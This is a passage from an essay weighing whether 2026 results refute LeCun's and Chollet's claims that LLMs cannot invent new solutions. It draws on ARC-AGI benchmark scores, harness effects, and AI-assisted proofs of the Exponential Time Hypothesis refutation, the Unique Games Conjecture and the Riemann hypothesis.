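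Some of that rise may reflect preparation. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, Chollet wrote that the big labs had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. Two years earlier he had warned Patel that a developer could generate so many similar puzzles that some would overlap with the hidden ones. In terms of his formula, this raises the system's priors by an amount that can't be determined from the score. A system may also produce a correct grid without fully understanding the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse its rule in closely related cases.

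ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The *Game Schema* by ARC Prize specifies grids of up to 64 by 64 cells, each with one of 16 values. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. It has to try actions, work out what they do and what would count as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, because an agent's actions are its experience of the game.

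The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that, at launch, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July "scandalous", but scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
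|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The estimate for Sol comes from a note on the published scorecard that intenex quotes. Mowshowitz reports the November results, giving Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

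A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a working procedure. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. With so little reasoning to preserve, most of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game. The model could already infer the rules, and poor memory was limiting its score. LeCun says LLMs lack persistent memory, among other things, but here ordinary software supplied much of it without retraining.

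TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. Under Chollet's definition, the additions matter only if they contain knowledge of the task. OpenAI's harness uses documented features that any developer can call, so it seems to serve as a working aid, like a notebook, rather than a source of answers. The standard-harness results are still the right ones for comparing models, and there GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as Sol.

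GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". These results are strong evidence that the model learns efficiently within a game. They do not settle how it compares with people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its training had prepared it for such games.

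### Symbolic models of the games

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, then used them to track the game and plan. In one game it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and which control performed each operation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" and added that nobody knows yet how robust the ability is.

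Chollet's 2019 sketch began with a small language for describing puzzles. A machine would search for programs written in this language. GPT-6 Astra's notes serve a similar purpose, since they are explicit rules the model can apply to situations it has not yet seen. Chollet thought people would have to build the basic concepts into the language, but Astra made up its own notation during the game. This supports his view that symbolic rules help with new problems, and counts against his view that LLMs can only retrieve old rules.

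Other developers put more of the structure into the harness. The agent toolkit Strands Agents has a harness that checks a model's plan, carries it out, records the results and starts again. Over 25 games, its agent wrote 734 scripts. Its method scored about as well as Schema, a specialised harness for ARC-AGI-3, while using a fraction of the tokens. Like the systems Chollet prescribes, Schema and similar harnesses combine a neural network with conventional software that follows an explicit procedure. But people designed the procedure, so by his own reasoning they deserve some of the credit. Results on the 25 public games also need caution, because a participant in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* quotes the test's designers as saying that these games are "materially easier" than the private ones.

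### Moving goalposts or a remaining gap

Each time models have come close to solving an ARC test, ARC Prize has released or announced a harder one. Commenters on Hacker News call this moving the goalposts. In 2019, Chollet answered a similar complaint, that critics respond to every success in AI with "that's not thinking". He argued that if intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, no single skill can demonstrate it. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

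The record partly supports this defence. The definition has changed little since 2019, and in February 2026, before ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet predicted that models would saturate it in "about one year". After GPT-6 Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI.

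However, a gap that keeps closing cannot support a claim about what LLMs will never do. In 2024 Chollet argued that if LLMs could put together new programs, "however simple", they should be able to solve ARC. They now solve it, so either they can put together new programs or the puzzles could be solved by memorisation after all. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation for results on ARC-AGI-2, which labs targeted, than on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by acting.

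High ARC scores may still be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the tests could measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle, and Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not shown that ARC scores predict performance elsewhere. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Knoop sees invention as the major remaining gap. Astra could make sense of an unfamiliar environment and pursue goals in it, but in September 2026 Knoop saw no evidence that it could invent new concepts or research programmes. ARC-AGI-4 will focus on that ability, which is much closer to Wolf's test of asking new questions than to completing a grid.

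## Whether the mathematical results of 2026 refute the claim

Open mathematical problems test LeCun's and Chollet's claim more strictly than ARC puzzles do. A model that solves a puzzle may have seen something similar in its training data, but the training data can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The model can have memorized at most pieces of the solution. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved many open problems. Three famous ones differ in how much help the model had.

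### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that any method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c greater than 1. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, the hypothesis was a foundational assumption of theoretical computer science for 27 years.

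On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps. The exponent o(n) becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so the number of steps eventually drops below cⁿ for every c greater than 1. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the model found the core of the algorithm with "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic does not say there who gave the model the problem. An OpenAI model independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that no such algorithm exists, at about the same time.

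Claude wrote 14 million tokens in the process, roughly the length of a hundred novels. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an error the model could not repair, the chance of success under LeCun's formula would have been less than one in a million. The model presumably made many mistakes and recovered from them.

Lean checked the proof. AI models wrote the Lean version, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof, according to Anthropic's paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The algorithm has no practical use because, as Voss reports, it beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

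The result counts against the idea that training on human text limits a model to accepted opinion. Computer scientists had based work on the hypothesis for decades, and a model trained to continue their writing showed that it was false.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about problems in which many constraints must hold at once. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution to such a problem can be extremely hard to find, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

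OpenAI gave one of its models about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October 2026, it published papers on the 372 that the model had at least partly solved, including this one. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took, on average, as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the messages she sent him that night. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code stores information with so much redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. She said the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already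 knew, and called it "alien craziness". OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders cannot rule out hints in the others. But it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI hinted at a construction that a leading specialist had never seen.

The proof has a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the main claims, it had to combine statements from throughout the paper.

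### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the primes are spread. If each whole number x were prime at random with probability 1/ln x, the number of primes up to n would differ from its expected value by about √n. According to the hypothesis, the true number of primes stays about that close to the same expected value, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

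Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and that he found the right full-scale setting for them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

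He mentions tens of suggestions that amazed him and describes one. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for polynomials instead of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on how many times a root is repeated, which can be found by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X over the primes. Alpöge thought this line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

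The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted that statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

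Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects to giving AI alone the credit. He argues that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it without him. Alpöge's account supports the claim about guidance. If this were the only result, one could fairly say that a person had the original idea and a model carried it through, although that would understate what Alpöge credits to Claude. Marcus's objection does not apply to the 3-SAT algorithm, so that less famous result is better evidence that a model can make a discovery by itself.

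Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, as an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The comparison does not fit the 3-SAT case, since 14 million tokens is far too little text to find such an algorithm by blind trial and error. He makes a better point about Lean and Mathlib. Medicine and business have no program that can check with certainty whether an answer is right, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them, though this does not make the proofs any less new.

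### Counterexamples and general proofs

A sceptic could accept all three results and still suspect that LLMs are good only at a narrow kind of mathematics, usually said to be finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement, and a long search might find one without much insight.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers took up this idea in August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he wrote that LLMs could also prove difficult statements, but that they had solved almost all of their most famous problems by then by finding counterexamples. He warned that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of how things stood in early August.

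Gowers also showed that "counterexample" is hard to define. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The negation is that for every N, some odd number of at least N is not such a sum. Formally, Vinogradov refuted the negation by finding one N for which it fails, but nobody would call his theorem a counterexample. The label depends on where the difficulty lies, and for Vinogradov it lay in proving something about every large odd number.

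Leech and colleagues described most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release as general proofs and counted 78 (21%) as counterexamples. The release therefore does not support the idea that LLMs are especially good at finding counterexamples.

Gowers argued in August that if LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a much bigger flood of results. The October release looks like such a flood, and by December *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) was calling frontier AI systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems. But the model behind the release failed on more than nine in ten of the problems it was given. It fully solved only 63% of the 372, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. According to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate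 as of 20 November.

### Proofs that people do not yet understand

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians should want more from a proof than correctness. They say a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can understand and share, so that anyone with the training can check it and believe the theorem without taking another person's word for it. They admit that proofs written by people often have gaps and small mistakes, but argue that a proof people understand also passes on ideas that others can use.

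The Riemann proof does not yet meet this standard. Alpöge did not release a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000. Alpöge also bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. The page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

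De Toffoli and Duede make a good case about what mathematics is for, but a proof can be new before anyone understands it. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true until November 2026. LeCun claimed that LLMs could not find new solutions, and he did not require that people be able to understand those solutions.

Some of the ideas are already proving usable. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The October release also included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite it. Alpöge's timeline of his work begins with an announcement OpenAI made on the same day, so he and Claude seem to have built on another company's AI result within six weeks. Aaronson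 still expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the Riemann proof themselves.

### Solving and asking

All three results count as solving, the second level on the scale of retrieving, solving and asking, because people had posed the problems and the solutions were new to everyone. LeCun said in March 2025 that LLM-based systems would be unable to "invent solutions to new problems", and for mathematics that is now false. The results also contradict Chollet's view in 2024 that LLMs cannot build a solution when no stored template fits. They provide little evidence of how intelligent the models are by his measure, because nobody outside the companies knows how much training the models needed.

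One can still argue that the models only recombine old ideas, though Gasarch joked that most mathematicians also do this and write up the results badly. The mathematician Roman Sauer described an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that in his view "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Chollet thinks novelty comes from this kind of recombination, and it is very close to what Patel had asked for in 2023.

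There is much less evidence that models can ask good questions. The closest case is from August 2026, when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the minimum share of those zeros known to lie on the line. Nobody had asked for this result, and Anthropic calls it an unintended by-product. But Claude had moved to an easier question that mathematicians had been working on for a long time, which falls short of posing a new one. It also doubted its own finding until someone encouraged it.

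The mathematician Gabriel Peyré accepts that AI can find proofs he would have missed. In *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* (2026), he says it is weaker at asking the right questions and at sensing which connections are worth exploring. In his research on how cells develop, the hard part is often formulating a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about the cells. Only one of OpenAI's 700 or so manuscripts was related to his research.

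Tom Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) gives a reason to expect this gap to last. It starts from Einstein's description of discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy granted in January 2026 that AI was rapidly mastering deduction, but argued that LLMs have no mechanism for abduction, the invention of new explanatory hypotheses. His example is general relativity, because Einstein had little data to generalise from. Like LeCun, Zahavy thinks that world models could supply the missing mechanism.

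The mathematical results do not refute this, since each starts from axioms that people had already chosen. But they make it harder to treat proof as mere deduction. Logic can confirm that a chain of √X theta lifts works, but somebody or something first has to guess that it might. Claude made that guess, which was a hypothesis about what would make a proof succeed. A physical theory also has to explain observations, so it may require an ability that mathematics does not test. Still, the claim that LLMs are structurally incapable of the jump needs more support now than it did in January.

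### LeCun's replies

In September 2026, someone told LeCun that events had disproved his 2025 claim about LLMs. He replied, "Nope. It's still true", and pointed to the lack of household robots, to self-driving cars, and to people's ability to learn to drive in hours. By then, OpenAI had announced the ten solutions that Gowers discussed.

That same month Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each achievement by saying that nobody had denied it and naming something AI cannot do yet. This only partly fits LeCun. He was already citing driving and fast learning in March 2025, so he did not make up a new test. He used them to argue that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and they are still relevant to that claim, but they do not answer the point about invention.

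LeCun addressed the question more directly in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI's release. He said that predicting the next word works very well for tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is far less predictable. The source is IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Korea Herald. He spoke before the companies announced the 3-SAT algorithm and the Riemann proof, so he was not responding to either.

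If "predictable" means that a text has a limited vocabulary and fixed rules, LeCun's explanation is consistent with his older argument that words are easier to predict than video. But he would then be accepting that a system trained to predict tokens can do original work in any subject that consists of symbols. If "predictable" means that mathematicians could have foreseen the answers, his explanation is wrong. A specialist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture did not recognise the code that proved it. LeCun would also gain little by saying that these systems are not pure LLMs, since they still work in tokens.
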